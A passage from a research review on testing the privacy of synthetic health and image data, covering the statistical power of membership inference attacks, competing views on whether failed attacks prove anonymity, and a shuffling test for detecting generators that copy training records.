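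The calibrated attack probably failed because most candidates tied with the same score. At this size, the design left at most 1,406 MIMIC-IV records as reference data, compared with about 16,800 records standing in for synthetic data, so nearly every candidate was closer to the stand-ins. The attack's formula turns large differences into values that a computer rounds to exactly 1. Ties may also explain why two attacks on GHOSTS had an AUC of exactly 0.50 at every size from 25 to 2,000 stays, with the TPR and FPR both at 0.

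### How large a leak each test could miss

If a generator completely exposes a share c of its members and reveals nothing about the rest, a perfect attack has an AUC of only 0.5 + c/2. For the AUC to be at least two standard errors above chance, c must therefore be at least four times the standard error. The table applies this to the three studies.

| Test | Standard error at chance | Members who could be fully exposed before the AUC rises by two standard errors |
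|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, average of 50 runs | 0.002 | about 40 of 5,250 |
| Masud and Hasan, stroke | 0.018 | about 260 of 3,577 |
| Zhumagambetov and colleagues, 500 stays | 0.018 | about 37 of 500 |
| Zhumagambetov and colleagues, 21,057 stays | 0.003 | about 240 of 21,057 |

These figures make the tests look better than they are because they are based on the assumption that the attack finds every exposed person. That assumption is reasonable for the nearest-sample attack if the generator copies whole records, but not for an attack that uses disease predictions. The first row is also calculated as if the 50 runs were independent, although they reuse the same people. None of the studies tested attacks on the most unusual patients separately, and averages can hide a severe leak about those patients.

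### Low practical risk or an unproved claim

Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that synthetic clinical data "can be regarded as anonymous under reasonable and verifiable conditions", which include training on more than about 500 records. Their case is good. They tried several types of attack on four generators, and the two that passed the check found nothing in the larger tests. In GAN-Leaks, too, AUCs fell close to 0.5 once the training sets were large enough. A real attacker would probably have less accurate information about the target than these attackers had. Differential privacy could provide a privacy guarantee but often makes the data less useful, and for many hospitals the alternative to synthetic data is to share nothing. Zhumagambetov and colleagues acknowledge that they trained on only one database and that better attacks will probably shrink the margin of safety, and they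 recommend testing every model before release.

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, argue that privacy is a claim about what an attacker can infer, not a property that data has because a model generated it. Researchers can use synthetic data to reduce people's exposure without making any such claim. But if they call the data private, Zhao and colleagues want them to meet three conditions:

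- They state the attacker and the kind of inference that the claim covers.
- They state which risks the claim leaves out.
- They provide evidence, such as a differential privacy guarantee with its epsilon, a test using inference attacks, or separate risk figures for different groups.

A formal guarantee is therefore one way to support a privacy claim, but not the only one. Zhao and colleagues reviewed papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. At the conference they examined most closely, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data supported their privacy claims with a guarantee or an attack. They accept that a failed attack is informative, but they object to treating it as conclusive, especially since the remaining risk tends to fall on people with rare records.

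By this standard, Kim et al. and Zhumagambetov et al. describe their attackers and provide evidence, while Masud and Hasan give too little detail about theirs. Masud and Hasan nevertheless state in their ethics section that they "empirically verified" the preservation of privacy, based on AUCs near 0.5.

Both positions call for testing each release, but they differ on how much a failed attack proves. There is strong evidence that today's distance attacks fail for typical patients in a large intensive-care dataset, but that doesn't justify calling the data anonymous for everyone in it. The threshold of 500 records also doesn't hold for other generators. In GAN-Leaks, the calibrated attack reached an AUC of 0.84 against a WGAN-GP trained on 2,048 hospital patients.

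### Exact tests for copied training records

A data holder may also want to know whether the generator reproduces training records more often than chance would explain. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, developed a test for this that doesn't need a second generator:

1. The data holder takes equal numbers of training records and held-out records, divided at random before training, and a set of generated records.
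2. The data holder counts the generated records that are nearly identical to a training record, and subtracts the number that are nearly identical to a held-out record.
3. The data holder shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" among the real records and repeats the count, for example 199 times.
4. If b of the B shuffles give a difference at least as large as the true labels do, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B).

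A generator that has learned only the general pattern of the population should not favor the training records over the held-out ones, so the true labels should look like any other shuffle of the labels. The test is "exact" because its false alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level, no matter how few records there are. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005.

The shuffling test avoids an error that can affect the test in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, which checks whether generated records lie closer to the training set than held-out records do. If a generator produces mostly average records, they will lie closer to real records in general, so the test can report copying that did not happen. Majhi and Bagchi showed this using normally distributed data in ten dimensions and a generator that never saw the training set but produced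 less varied records than the population. The data-copying test reported copying with a score of −9.8, where about −2 would already be significant. The shuffling test, which used the share of generated records whose nearest real record was a training record, found no significant evidence of copying (p = 0.91).

Majhi and Bagchi then tested 29 image generators trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, counting an image as a copy if its distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. Four generators, all of them diffusion models trained on 500 images or fewer, copied heavily, and the test detected all four. The 13 GANs and autoencoders made no copies, and the test flagged none of them. When Majhi and Bagchi replaced 10 of the 500 samples from a clean diffusion model with near-copies of training images, the test detected them in every trial.

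An evaluation that measured only the AUC of a membership inference attack would have missed those ten copies. The model had 5,000 training images, so ten exposed members would raise the AUC by 0.001. Majhi and Bagchi also applied the same shuffling procedure to the share of samples whose nearest real image was a training image, instead of the count of near-copies, and the result was significant for 3 of the 13 GANs and autoencoders. Those three models depended on their particular training images, although they reproduced none of them. That dependence may be enough for a membership inference attack, so a generator that passes the test for copies can still reveal who was in its training set.

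Only someone who has the training set can test for copies, whereas an outsider can attempt a membership inference attack on a single person's record. The test for copies covers only the samples that the data holder checked, so passing it doesn't prove that a generator never copies.
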